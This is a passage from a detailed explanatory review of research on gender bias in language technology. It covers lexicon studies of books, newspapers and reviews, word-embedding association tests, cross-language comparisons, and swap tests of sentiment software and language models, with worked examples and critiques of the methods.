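| Professor reviews, verbs | respond, help, love, communicate | teach, challenge, solve, ramble |
| Professor reviews, adjectives | kind, caring, rude, beautiful | knowledgeable, brilliant, arrogant, practical |

A program then grouped words with similar contexts. In the magazines, all 25 words in a group about clothing were linked to women, while 16 of the 20 in a group about films were linked to men. In the reviews, all 13 words in a group about communication were linked to women, and eight of the nine in a group about knowledge and ideas were linked to men.

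In the reviews, "caring" and "brilliant" were both compliments, but only "brilliant" described academic ability. "Hot" and "beautiful" were also linked to women, so students commented on women's appearance even when reviewing their teaching. Communication was still a larger theme in the reviews than appearance.

Chang and McKeown did not measure sentiment, but the reviews came with ratings from "awful" to "awesome", so researchers could compare how students criticise women and men who received the same rating. The method also counts every word in a text, whatever it refers to. "Wife" was linked to men because articles about male celebrities mention their wives. "Assault" and "misconduct" were also linked to men, but the counts do not show whether an article presented the man as the culprit.

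### Swiss newspapers by gender of author

A writer's gender could influence these patterns, but Hoyle and colleagues did not account for it. *Is Gender Reference Gender-specific?* (Klenner and Massey, 2024) did, using nearly three million German-language articles published by four Swiss newspapers between 2019 and 2022. Men wrote about 74% of them.

They used a hand-made lexicon of 7,580 words to find positive and negative phrases about people, such as "the extraordinary actress". They used a separate set of rules for about 1,000 verbs to identify who did something good or bad and who benefited or suffered. In a sentence about a murder, for example, the murderer is a negative actor and the victim is negatively affected.

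| How the article presents the person | Women's share, female authors | Women's share, male authors |
|---|---|---|
| Described positively | 27% | 19% |
| Described negatively | 21% | 16% |
| Does something good | 33% | 22% |
| Does something bad | 19% | 17% |
| Benefits | 28% | 21% |
| Suffers harm | 27% | 20% |

Every difference between female and male authors was significant except the one for people who do something bad. Klenner and Massey conclude that authors focus more on their own gender, both positively and negatively. Topics could explain some of this, for instance if editors more often send women to cover women's sport. The significance tests also treat references as independent, although one reporter may write about the same politician hundreds of times.

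Klenner and Massey's figures allow a rough comparison of how negative the newspapers were about women and about men, which they did not test directly. Women make up a larger share of the people described positively than of those described negatively. The odds of being described positively rather than negatively are therefore about 1.4 times as high for women as for men in articles by women, and about 1.2 times as high in articles by men. Women also make up a larger share of those who suffer harm than of those who do something bad, which fits Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger's finding that German newspapers associate men with crime.

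In German, a masculine plural such as "Ermittler" (investigators) can refer to a mixed group, but the program counted it as male. The true shares of women may therefore be higher in every row.

The strength of the words hardly depended on the author's gender. Female authors were slightly less negative about women in two newspapers, but both differences were below the usual threshold for a small effect.

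Some of the positive descriptions of women could also be benevolent sexism. Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) treated seemingly positive sentiment as one possible sign of it in the 10 million Reddit comments they collected from conversations about politicians.

### Whether the type of text explains the difference

Hoyle and colleagues analyzed all their books together, without separating them by genre or date. If women appear more often in novels and men more often in histories, a difference between the genres could look like a difference in how writers describe women and men.

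Suppose that 20% of the adjectives for people in novels concern the body, and 5% of those in histories, regardless of sex. If 70% of the descriptions of women come from novels but only 30% of those of men do, the combined figures are:

- women: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%
- men: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

Women's bodies appear to get much more attention than men's, although no type of text describes women and men differently. Including the noun's basic form in the model doesn't solve this problem, because "woman" and "man" may appear in different types of book.

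The objection is serious, but it probably does not explain the whole result. Chang and McKeown found a strong link between women and clothes within celebrity magazines alone, and some attention to women's looks in reviews of professors. But the German fiction studied by Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger also described men's bodies, with adjectives such as "gaunt" and "stocky", so the size of the gap in the books is uncertain. Running the model separately on novels and histories would show how much of it remains.

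Even within one type of text, women and men may have different roles. In articles about film, actresses wear gowns at award ceremonies, and far more directors are men than women. The articles may report these facts accurately, but a program that learns from them will still associate women with clothes and men with making films.

### Measuring bias with a biased lexicon

A second objection is that these studies measure unequal treatment with lexicons that may themselves be unfair. In the books, "unmarried" and "widowed" are among the most distinctive negative adjectives for women, though neither is a criticism. The opposite error is also possible, since "chaste" and "fertile" count as praise.

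This objection applies less to the finding about the body than to the finding that overall sentiment hardly differs, which depends entirely on the lexicon. The sex of the noun, its grammatical link to the adjective and the label "body" all come from other sources. The lexicon mainly affects whether an adjective is listed as positive, negative or neutral, and those lists are imprecise, since "financial" appears in all three for men.

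A merged lexicon can also inherit faults from its sources. *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) combined older resources into a new lexicon of about 100,000 words, taking its emotion labels from the NRC Emotion Lexicon. Nine researchers checked 350 words for qualities such as social value and politeness, and their labels agreed with the lexicon's an average of 64.2% of the time. They did not check the sentiment or emotion labels, because these came directly from existing lexicons. A faulty label, such as disgust for "lesbian", could therefore pass unnoticed from one lexicon to the next.

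Most of the disagreements were about whether a word was neutral. The researchers labelled words non-neutral 68% of the time, compared with 56% for the lexicon. The analysis of books used a different lexicon, but its one significant difference in sentiment also depends on which words count as neutral, so these disagreements are a reason for caution about that result.

Checking a lexicon for consistency does not solve the problem either. Klenner and Massey compared two German valence lexicons and chose the one with more similar scores for synonyms. This test can detect erratic scores, but a lexicon with equally low scores for every word for an unmarried woman would pass it.

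The same adjective can also be a compliment for one sex and a criticism for the other. The lists in *‘Medical Men’ and ‘Mad Women’* class "thin" as positive for a woman and negative for a man, and "big" the other way round. This may describe British attitudes accurately, but it builds a double standard into the measurement. A lexicon with a single score for "big" avoids that, but it cannot reflect that readers might take "a big woman" less kindly than "a big man".

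Researchers could measure this by showing some raters "a big woman" and others "a big man", then scoring the books with each set of ratings. An easier check would use results that Hoyle and colleagues already had. They averaged over settings in which the lexicon had almost no influence and settings in which it had a lot. Separate results for each setting would show how much the difference in positive adjectives depends on the lexicon.

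## Sexual and bodily associations in word embeddings trained on the web

Many widely used word embeddings are trained on text from web pages, some of it pornographic. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, took the 1,000 most frequent words clearly associated with women in one set of embeddings and sorted them by topic. Of these, 107 fell into two sexual groups, while none of the groups of words associated with men was sexual. Words associated with women were still slightly more pleasant on average than words associated with men, so a sentiment score alone would have missed the problem.

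### How the test scores a word

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words such as "salary" or "house" with men or women. Instead of reaction time, they used the cosine between two embeddings to measure how close the words are.

The 2022 study used a version that scores one word at a time by comparing it with two lists:

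- **Women (A):** female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister
- **Men (B):** male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother

The score of a word w is:

score(w) = ( mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ) / standard deviation of all sixteen cosines

A positive score means the word is closer to the words for women, and a negative score means it is closer to the words for men. Scores range from −2 to 2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, in either direction.

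This example uses two words for each sex and invented embeddings of three numbers (the real ones have 300). "Woman" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), "she" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "man" is (0.6, −0.8, 0) and "he" is (0.28, 0.96, 0). The words to score are "perfume", (1, 0, 0), and "gravel", (0.1, 0, 0.995). Each embedding has a length of 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For "perfume" and "woman", it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.8.

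| Word | woman | she | man | he | Difference between means | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfume | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.215 | 1.21 |
| gravel | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.0215 | 1.21 |

"Gravel" is only weakly associated with the four gender words, but it gets the same score as "perfume" because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the difference in the strength of their associations. A high score therefore means that a word is consistently more strongly associated with one sex than the other, though the association itself may be weak.

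### Why 77% of common words lean male

Caliskan and colleagues tested two sets of English embeddings, GloVe and fastText. Both come from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. GloVe's training text had 840 billion words and punctuation marks from the collection as it stood in 2014, and fastText's had 600 billion from May 2017. In both, most of the commonest words leaned towards men:

| Most frequent words | Lean male in GloVe | Lean male in fastText |
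|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

These figures include every score below zero, however small. Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, only 215 had at least a medium association with either sex, and 178 of those were more strongly associated with men.

Caliskan and colleagues take this as evidence that men are the default in online English. But part of the result probably comes from a flaw in the measurement. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* used the same sixteen gender words and found that common words look male even in shuffled text. Embeddings reflect how common a word is as well as what it means, and in the English Wikipedia "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. In GloVe, rare words also leaned female after shuffling. Such a flaw would produce the fall from 93%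 to 55% as the list takes in rarer words.

The flaw can reverse the result for a single word. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), making "he" rare enough in the training text caused GloVe to place "war" and "battle" closer to women than it placed "hostess". The 77% is therefore a poor measure of whether men are the default in web text, though they may well be, and the counts of "he" and "she" on Wikipedia suggest they are.

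### The sexual clusters

To find topics, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words that scored at least 0.5 and were statistically significant (p < 0.05), and the 1,000 most frequent that scored −0.5 or lower. They then used k-means clustering, which puts each word in the group whose average embedding is closest to its own. They settled on eleven groups for each sex and named them by hand.

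| Associated with women | Associated with men |
|---|---|
| two groups of sexual words | war and violence |
| beauty and appearance | two groups about sports |
| fashion and lifestyle | two groups about engineering |
| cooking and kitchen | big technology companies |
| luxury and lifestyle | God and religion |
| health and relationships | adventure and music |
| celebrities and modelling | numbers, dates and measurements |
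| female names | male names |
| advertising words, web article titles | non-English words |

One group of sexual words has 67 entries, nearly all in lower case, and the other has 40, nearly all capitalised. Together they make up 10.7% of the 1,000 words. GloVe treats "Nude" and "nude" as different words, so the groups overlap. They contain 81 different words if capitalisation is ignored.

The 10.7% also includes many words that are not sexual in themselves. The groups contain "girl", "teen", "Mom", "Wife", "Asian", "movies", "galleries" and "webcam" alongside "porn", "slut" and "breasts". Caliskan and colleagues conclude that such words took on sexual associations from the contexts in which they occur. The presence of "galleries" and "webcam" suggests that some of those contexts were pages advertising pornography. "Lesbian" is in both groups. Raters for the NRC Emotion Lexicon linked that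 word to disgust, but a lexicon built from these embeddings could give it an unfair score even if no rater had done so.

*Flattening Fantasies* (2026), a study of embeddings made from the titles of pornographic videos, found that the titles generally objectified women, while words for men often referred to manual or technical jobs, such as "plumber". If similar titles were in GloVe's training text, they would have added sexual associations mainly to words for women.

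The word "girl" may inflate the result, because it is among the eight words for women and also in both sexual groups. Any word that often appears near "girl" on pornographic sites therefore gets a higher female score. "Boy", its counterpart, is in none of the male groups. Repeating the test without this pair would show how much the overlap matters. The word-frequency flaw is less of a concern here, because it should affect a sexual word no more than an equally common word about gardening.

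The evidence about the body is more mixed. The beauty and appearance group has about 120 words, but most concern clothes, decoration or crafts, such as "earrings", "satin" and "quilt". Only a few name body parts, including "hair", "lip" and "waist". "Belly", "hips", "skin" and "pregnant" are in the health and relationships group, with "cancer" and "therapy". Some of the association between women and the body therefore comes from medical and family topics, which need not be demeaning.

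### More pleasant but less powerful

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the gender scores of about 19,660 words with people's ratings in the NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A positive correlation below means that words more associated with women had higher ratings.

| Rating | GloVe | fastText | GloVe, large gender scores only | fastText, large gender scores only |
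|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.09 |

These associations are all weak, but their direction is the same in both sets of embeddings. Words associated with women are more pleasant, and those associated with men suggest more energy and control. The female-associated words are more pleasant on average despite the sexual insults among them, because they also include many words like "delicious", "wedding" and "lovely", while the male-associated words include "kill", "terrorist" and "fraud". This combination of pleasantness and low dominance is close to benevolent sexism.

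### Forty-five languages

A study of more languages seems to point the other way. In *How Language Shapes Prejudice Against Women*, DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra compared words for women and men with 25 positive words, such as "love" and "honest", and 25 negative ones, such as "murder" and "ugly". For each gendered word, they calculated the average cosine similarity with the positive words minus the average with the negative words. They compared the totals for women and men and used a permutation test to check whether the gap could be due to chance.

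Young (2020), in *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders*, reports that in the Common Crawl results, words for men had a significant advantage in 19 of the 28 languages with grammatical gender, such as French and Russian, and in none of the 17 without it. English, which counted as genderless because its nouns have no gender, showed almost no difference.

The results for Wikipedia were less consistent. The difference was significant in 21 of 44 languages, including English, where it favoured men. In Korean, one of the 21, the averages favoured women.

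DeFranza and colleagues suggest that giving every noun a gender may constantly remind speakers of their attitudes to women and men. The difference between the two kinds of language remained when they controlled for language family and, in a separate analysis, for measures such as national gender equality. But these controls do not address the simpler possibility that grammar affects the measurement itself.

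### Larger lexicons and the opposite result

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) examined seven sets of English embeddings trained on news, Wikipedia, Twitter and Common Crawl, including two that match the GloVe and fastText embeddings Caliskan and colleagues later used. Rozado drew an axis from words for men to words for women and measured where the words of a sentiment lexicon fell along it. The main lexicon was a 3,623-word version of the General Inquirer, and sixteen others served as a check.

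On most of the gender axes, positive words were closer to women and negative words closer to men. The main exceptions were the Twitter embeddings, which showed no overall lean, and an axis made of first names, which was close to neutral in five of the seven sets. Removing a random quarter of the words that defined each axis hardly changed the general result, so it did not depend on a few gender words.

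Rozado concludes that concern about bias against women in embeddings is "perhaps overstated". He points out that "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" lean male, as do "programmer" and "engineer". He also reviewed 26 papers on gender bias in embeddings and found that 19 described bias against women and none considered bias against men. This is a fair criticism, because researchers who test for only one direction of bias are likely to miss the other.

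His results do not make the sexual clusters less of a problem, because an average over thousands of words cannot show whether "girl" has acquired sexual associations. Rozado also acknowledges that lexicons label words for both suffering and faults as negative, so some of the negative words close to words for men may describe victims.

### What could explain the disagreement

For English, much of the disagreement comes from the choice of positive and negative words. DeFranza and colleagues adapted their 50 words from the 2017 association test. When Rozado used that test's 50-word list on an axis from "male" to "female" words, he found no lean, although with the other lexicons positive words tended to fall closer to the female end. In a list this short, a handful of words can decide the result. For example, "family" is one of the 25 positive words and "divorce" is one of the negative ones.

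The gendered words differed too. Caliskan and colleagues used sixteen general words, while DeFranza and colleagues used 216 items, including "ovarian cancer", "estranged wife" and "widow". "Cancer" is also one of DeFranza and colleagues' negative words, so "ovarian cancer" was almost bound to look negative. The list for men had "prostate cancer", "estranged husband" and "widower", which should cancel out some of this effect.

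Grammar could explain much of the pattern across languages. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) showed in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* that embeddings encode the grammatical gender of nouns for objects and ideas, because these nouns appear with feminine or masculine articles and adjectives. In an earlier Polish test, women had seemed more closely linked to science than men were, partly because the list of science words contained feminine nouns.

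The word list in the 45-language study may have a similar problem. Five of its positive words are adjectives ("loyal", "gentle", "honest", "lucky" and "happy"), but only two of its negative words are ("ugly" and "rotten"). Dictionaries of many gendered languages list adjectives in the masculine form, such as "honesto" in Spanish. If the translations used these forms, the positive list would be closer to words for men than the negative list, whatever people thought of women. This would happen only in languages whose adjectives change with gender, which broadly fits the results.

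The same explanation would account for Young's finding that, in gendered languages, words for men were closer than words for women to terms for both competence and warmth, although the usual stereotype links warmth with women. Almost all of these terms are adjectives. Repeating the study with feminine and masculine forms of each adjective would test the explanation directly.

Correcting for grammatical gender can make measured bias larger. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trained a program to tell feminine from masculine nouns in French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, then removed the pattern it used from the embeddings. They repeated this until the program did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the measured social biases were stronger by 0.24 on average, on the same scale as the word scores above. Grammatical gender had hidden some stereotypes, so correcting for it in the 45-language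 study could strengthen or weaken that study's findings.

The training texts also affect the results. English embeddings trained on Wikipedia showed a male advantage, but those trained on Common Crawl did not when tested with the same word lists. Rozado's Twitter embeddings lacked the lean he found elsewhere.

### Whether the associations persist in current models

GloVe and fastText give each word a single embedding that mixes all its uses, so "girl" has the same embedding in a school report as on a pornographic site. Newer embedding models, many of them built from language models, can take in whole phrases or documents, and the surrounding words affect the result. Researchers still find gender associations in these models, often using the old tests. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a new way to measure associations in language models, still uses the word sets from 2017.

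The largest recent study, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026), measured the gender associations of 103,428 English words and phrases in twelve models, from GloVe to Qwen3 Embedding and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It compared these with people's ratings of how concrete each term is, from 1 for abstract ideas to 5 for things people can perceive directly. In all twelve models, concrete terms were associated more with women and abstract terms more with men. The 10% of terms most associated with women had an average concreteness rating of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the 10% most associated with men.

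The average correlation was weak (−0.17), and weaker for single words (−0.09), but it remained in eleven of the twelve models when the researchers controlled for word frequency, valence and several other properties. It also remained when they excluded words for people. Among words for communication, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were at the female end, and "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were at the male end.

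Concreteness is related to the finding about women's bodies, because people can perceive bodies, but it is much broader and also covers words like "rock." Guilbeault and Desikan did not measure sexual content separately.

Other studies of newer models found strong associations with stereotyped roles:

- **Job advertisements.** *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used the association test on artificial job postings in two current embedding models, Gemma and Qwen3. Twenty postings stressed communal qualities and twenty stressed agentic ones, meaning independence and drive. The communal ones were closer to women, with effects between 1.01 and 1.45.
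- **English and Hindi.** *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports effects of 0.94 for English and 0.93 for Hindi in a multilingual model. The researchers compared gendered words with sentences built from stereotyped adjectives and verbs, so the result confirms known stereotypes but could not have revealed new ones.
- **German job titles.** Faleńska, Basta and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, include a study by Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter of models that match job titles to official occupation codes. When the researchers changed a title from its masculine to its feminine form, such as "Autor" to "Autorin" (author), the five best suggestions changed in 54% to 82% of cases. The most accurate model did better with the feminine titles, by up to 18 percentage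 points.

Chat models can also have such associations, although researchers have to infer them from the models' answers. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) found gender stereotypes in the word associations of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, but stronger ones in people's. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), researchers asked nine models for the likely gender of a person in a sentence. The answer was "female" 14.2% of the time for neutral sentences, and 34.8% when the sentence mentioned something associated with women, even if only in passing. The low figure for neutral sentences suggests that these models also tend to default to male.

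None of these studies tested whether ordinary words for women still have sexual associations, and no one seems to have repeated the clustering with a current embedding model. Caliskan and colleagues published all 107 words, so researchers could score them in Qwen3 Embedding, once with "girl" and "boy" among the gender words and once without.

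## Sentiment software tested by swapping "she" for "he"

Biased word scores and embeddings affect users only if they change what software reports about a text, which a swap test checks directly. The largest such test, reported in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018), found a consistent gender gap in about three-quarters of 219 sets of results. The gaps were small and ran in both directions. When judging how positive a text was, more systems scored sentences about women higher than scored sentences about men higher.

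### One template filled both ways

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven sentence templates and filled them in to make the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences. The template "___ feels ___", for example, produces "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated".

The blank for the person can be filled in 60 ways: with either member of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my wife" and "my husband", or with one of 20 women's and 20 men's first names. Seven templates also have a blank for one of 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The other four templates, such as "I saw ___ in the market", express no emotion.

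The systems came from a 2018 competition on analysing tweets. Its five tasks were to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, a tweet's valence and how strongly its writer felt each of the four emotions. Fifty teams entered one or more tasks, so some teams produced several of the 219 sets of results. The teams also had to run their systems on the 8,640 sentences, but they learned what the sentences were for only afterwards, so they could not prepare for the test.

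For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the score of the male version from that of the female version:

Δ = score(female version) − score(male version)

If a system rates the sadness of the devastated daughter at 0.81 and that of the son at 0.78 (invented scores), Δ is 0.03. For first names, they compared the average over the women's names with the average over the men's. This gave eleven comparisons for each filling of a template, or 11 × (7 × 20 + 4) = 1,584 per system. A paired t-test then checked whether the average difference was too far from zero to be chance:

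t = mean(Δ) / ( s / √n )

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is 1,584. The researchers ran 438 tests for gender and race, so they counted a gap as significant only if p was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

With so many pairs, even this strict test detects tiny gaps. If the average difference is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.04, t is about 5, which is easily significant. A significant gap in this study is therefore consistent but not necessarily large. The pairs also reuse the same few nouns, so a system that scores "girlfriend" oddly does so in 144 pairs.

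### Which sex got the higher scores

| Task | Sets of results | Women significantly higher | Men significantly higher | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 219 | 98 | 69 | 52 |

The valence row bears most directly on the claim that software treats words for women as more negative, and it mostly contradicts that claim. Of the 36 systems, 22 scored sentences about women as more positive and only nine scored them as less positive.

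Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that the results match the stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The second match is hard to check from these totals, because they combine sentences in which the person frightens someone ("This man made me feel scared") with sentences in which the person is afraid.

Among systems with a significant gap, the average difference was at most 0.03 in either direction. This average was calculated separately for pairs in which women scored higher and pairs in which men did, so the net gap was even smaller. The largest difference for a single pair was 0.34.

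A small gap in scores can matter near a cut-off. Suppose a company's software passes complaints to a manager if their anger score is at least 0.70. If the same complaint scored 0.71 from a man and 0.69 from a woman, the software would pass on only the man's.

The systems without a significant gap were not necessarily fairer. On the four emotion tasks, their scores changed about twice as much within individual pairs as the other systems' scores did, but the changes cancelled out across pairs. Most of these systems also did poorly on the real tweets.

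On the neutral sentences alone, only 29 of the 219 sets of results had a significant gap, partly because there were 44 pairs to compare. Five of the valence systems favoured women and none favoured men. The average differences tended to be larger than in the full set, probably because a word like "devastated" largely determines the score of any sentence that contains it.

Many teams used word embeddings and lexicons, including the NRC lexicons and AFINN, so flaws in those resources could have contributed to the bias. But those flaws can't be the only cause, because the organisers' own simple system learned only from the words in the training tweets and still scored men higher for anger, fear and sadness and women higher for valence. The teams' systems tended to score women higher for anger, which suggests that added resources or different learning methods can reverse a bias in the training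 data.

### Earthquake sentences and five current tools

Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, tested five tools that are in wide use: the lexicon-based programs SentimentR, TextBlob and VADER, Microsoft's Azure service, and a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. They filled two templates, "My ___ is in an earthquake" and "My ___ is an earthquake", with nine sets of family words. Each set had a word for a woman, one for a man and a neutral one. These are some of the results for the first template:

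| Words (woman / man / neutral) | SentimentR score | Azure's probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| wife / husband / spouse | −0.20 / −0.20 / 0.04 | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.70 |
| daughter / son / child | 0.04 / −0.20 / 0.04 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.72 |
| sister / brother / sibling | −0.20 / −0.04 / −0.20 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.61 |
| aunt / uncle / "pibling" | −0.10 / −0.20 / −0.20 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.76 |
| mother / father / parent | −0.20 / −0.20 / −0.20 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.80 |

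Neither tool consistently favoured one sex. Across all eighteen pairs, Azure's average probability of "negative" was 0.79 for women and 0.78 for men. The relationship named mattered more than gender. Among the women in the first template, the probability ranged from 0.63 for "girlfriend" to 0.87 for "mother".

SentimentR's gaps probably come from individual lexicon entries. The program adds up the word scores and divides the total by the square root of the number of words. Its results fit a lexicon that gives "earthquake" −0.5, "daughter" +0.6 and "brother" +0.4, but has no score for "son" or "sister". The sentence about the daughter then scores (−0.5 + 0.6) / √6 = 0.04, and the one about the son scores −0.5 / √6 = −0.20. AFINN scores "hero" but not "heroine", which would have a similar effect.

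VADER and TextBlob rated every sentence as neutral and so showed no gap. As Yeganegi and colleagues point out, a tool that rates everything neutral passes any swap test but is useless. VADER's ratings probably also came out neutral because the researchers treated its positive, neutral and negative scores as probabilities. The scores are the shares of the text in each category, and the neutral share is the largest in most ordinary sentences.

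The researchers then took 10,053 posts on X, formerly Twitter, from the morning after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco. Of these, 137 contained gendered words. GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced the gendered words with words for the other sex and with neutral words. The proportions of positive, neutral and negative posts barely changed with any of the five tools.

The proposed remedy, which needs no retraining, is to score the original text, the swapped version and the neutral version, then average the three scores. In SentimentR, the sentences about the daughter and the son both then score (0.04 − 0.20 + 0.04) / 3 = −0.04. Averaging always makes the two scores equal, but the neutral word can introduce an error. "Wife" and "husband" already had the same score of −0.20, and averaging in "spouse" changes both to −0.12.

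A related problem is that Yeganegi and colleagues' bias index can be high even when a program treats the female and male words identically. The index adds the distance between the original and neutral versions to the distance between the swapped and neutral versions. SentimentR treats "wife" and "husband" identically, but the index for that pair is 0.49, one of the program's higher values.

### Swap tests of language models

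Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, used the Equity Evaluation Corpus to test four small language models (TinyLlama, Phi-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), asking each to rate the intensity of the emotion in a sentence from 1 to 100. All four gave slightly higher ratings to sentences about women. The researchers compared averages without the significance test from 2018, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

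Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, tested longer texts. They made a female and a male version of 1,000 automatically written descriptions of people in photographs, and asked six models to pick each person's likely emotions from a list of 26. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant difference between the two versions for any emotion. There were significant differences for doubt or confusion in GPT-4o mini, for pleasure in Mistral, and for anticipation and sensitivity in Llama.

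Four of the 155 tests gave significant results, when chance alone would produce about eight. The study is therefore weak evidence that any of these models has a gender gap for a particular emotion. The models may still have a slight general lean, because five of the six assigned more emotions in total to women than to men. For GPT-5 mini, the totals were 4,610 and 4,553, a difference of about 1%. The test also compared only totals, so it would miss a model that changed its answer for many descriptions if the changes balanced out.

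Herbert and colleagues tried four remedies on Mistral:

- **An instruction.** Adding "Disregard any gender bias you have" left one emotion with a significant gap, as before.
- **Examples.** Showing the model two matching descriptions with the same correct answers increased the number to five.
- **Reasoning.** Asking the model to explain its choices left one, for happiness instead of pleasure.
- **Further training.** Training on 100 other descriptions, each in a female and a male version with the same labels, reduced the number to zero.

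With 26 tests per remedy, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the drop from one to zero is weak evidence for training. The measured differences are better evidence, since they fell almost to nothing for most emotions. But the researchers did not check whether the retrained model still chose the right emotions, so the differences may have shrunk because the model became less accurate.

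It is hard to say whether the gap has shrunk since 2018, because nobody has repeated the original test with the same scoring and statistics. The newer studies found small gaps, mostly inconsistent in direction, but the typical gap was small in 2018 too. None of these studies covers a model released in 2026.

### Accuracy and the gender of the author

Software can also be less accurate for texts written by one gender than by the other, regardless of whom or what the texts describe. A swap test cannot detect this, because changing "he" to "she" in a man's review doesn't change his writing style.

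Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, compared men's and women's TripAdvisor reviews of British hotels and restaurants. A lexicon-based program was worse at detecting men's opinions because men expressed them less explicitly. Adapting the lexicon to each gender did not demonstrably help.

A second study, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), found the same pattern in software that learns from examples. Thelwall used equal numbers of reviews at each of the five rating levels, so men's and women's reviews were equally favourable overall. For three-star hotels, the correlation between the program's estimates and the reviewers' own ratings was about 0.78 for women and 0.76 for men. Training on reviews by one gender usually helped a little, but doubling the mixed training data always helped more. The study inferred gender from first names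 and discarded about 70% of reviewers, so it may not represent people who use pseudonyms.

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a difference in the same direction. It analysed 1.7 million posts by about 147,000 users of TalkLife, a site where people share their feelings and label each post with their mood. The researchers grouped sixteen of these moods as positive or negative, then counted how often classifiers chose the opposite sentiment and how often they chose neutral.

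The tools included VADER, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, LIWC, several trained classifiers and nine language models. Before looking at the data, the researchers registered their plan for all the tools except the language models. In the registered part of the study, errors of the first kind were significantly more common for men in all 18 tool-sentiment pairs and in 43 of the 45 tool-emotion pairs. They were not significantly more common for women in any pair. All nine language models also made more errors on men's posts.

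People also find men's emotions harder to identify. When readers guessed the writer's emotion in an existing set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, they were wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. This supports Thelwall's explanation that men's feelings are less explicit in the text, although classifiers could also have learned the pattern from human labels. Some of the errors may come from the text rather than the software, because a person who feels lonely can write a post that contains no sign of it.

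Smirnov and colleagues calculated how far unequal accuracy could create a false difference between two groups who feel the same. If the error rate is e for women and e + d for men, the share of posts in which the software detects the emotion is higher for women by:

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − d) − 1

If the error rates were 30% and 37%, for example, k would be 0.70 / 0.63 − 1, or about 11%. In the study, k was above 10% in 48% of tool-mood combinations, and its maximum was about 50%. Average k was highest for "excited" (24%) and lowest for "annoyed" (4%).

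These figures assume that one group is all women and the other all men. With the invented rates above, a group that is 60% women would appear only about 2% more emotional than one that is 40% women. The problem is therefore most serious for studies that compare the sexes directly, and for services that look for signs of distress, where it could mean men in trouble get less help. Thelwall suggests measuring accuracy separately for each gender and correcting the results accordingly.

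### Whether templates predict behaviour on real text

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the Equity Evaluation Corpus as a stress test that does not try to mirror real populations.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* explains that the template also fixes each sentence's emotion label, so no human judgement can bias the labels. This makes the cause of a gap clear, but it doesn't show how often the gap would occur in practice.

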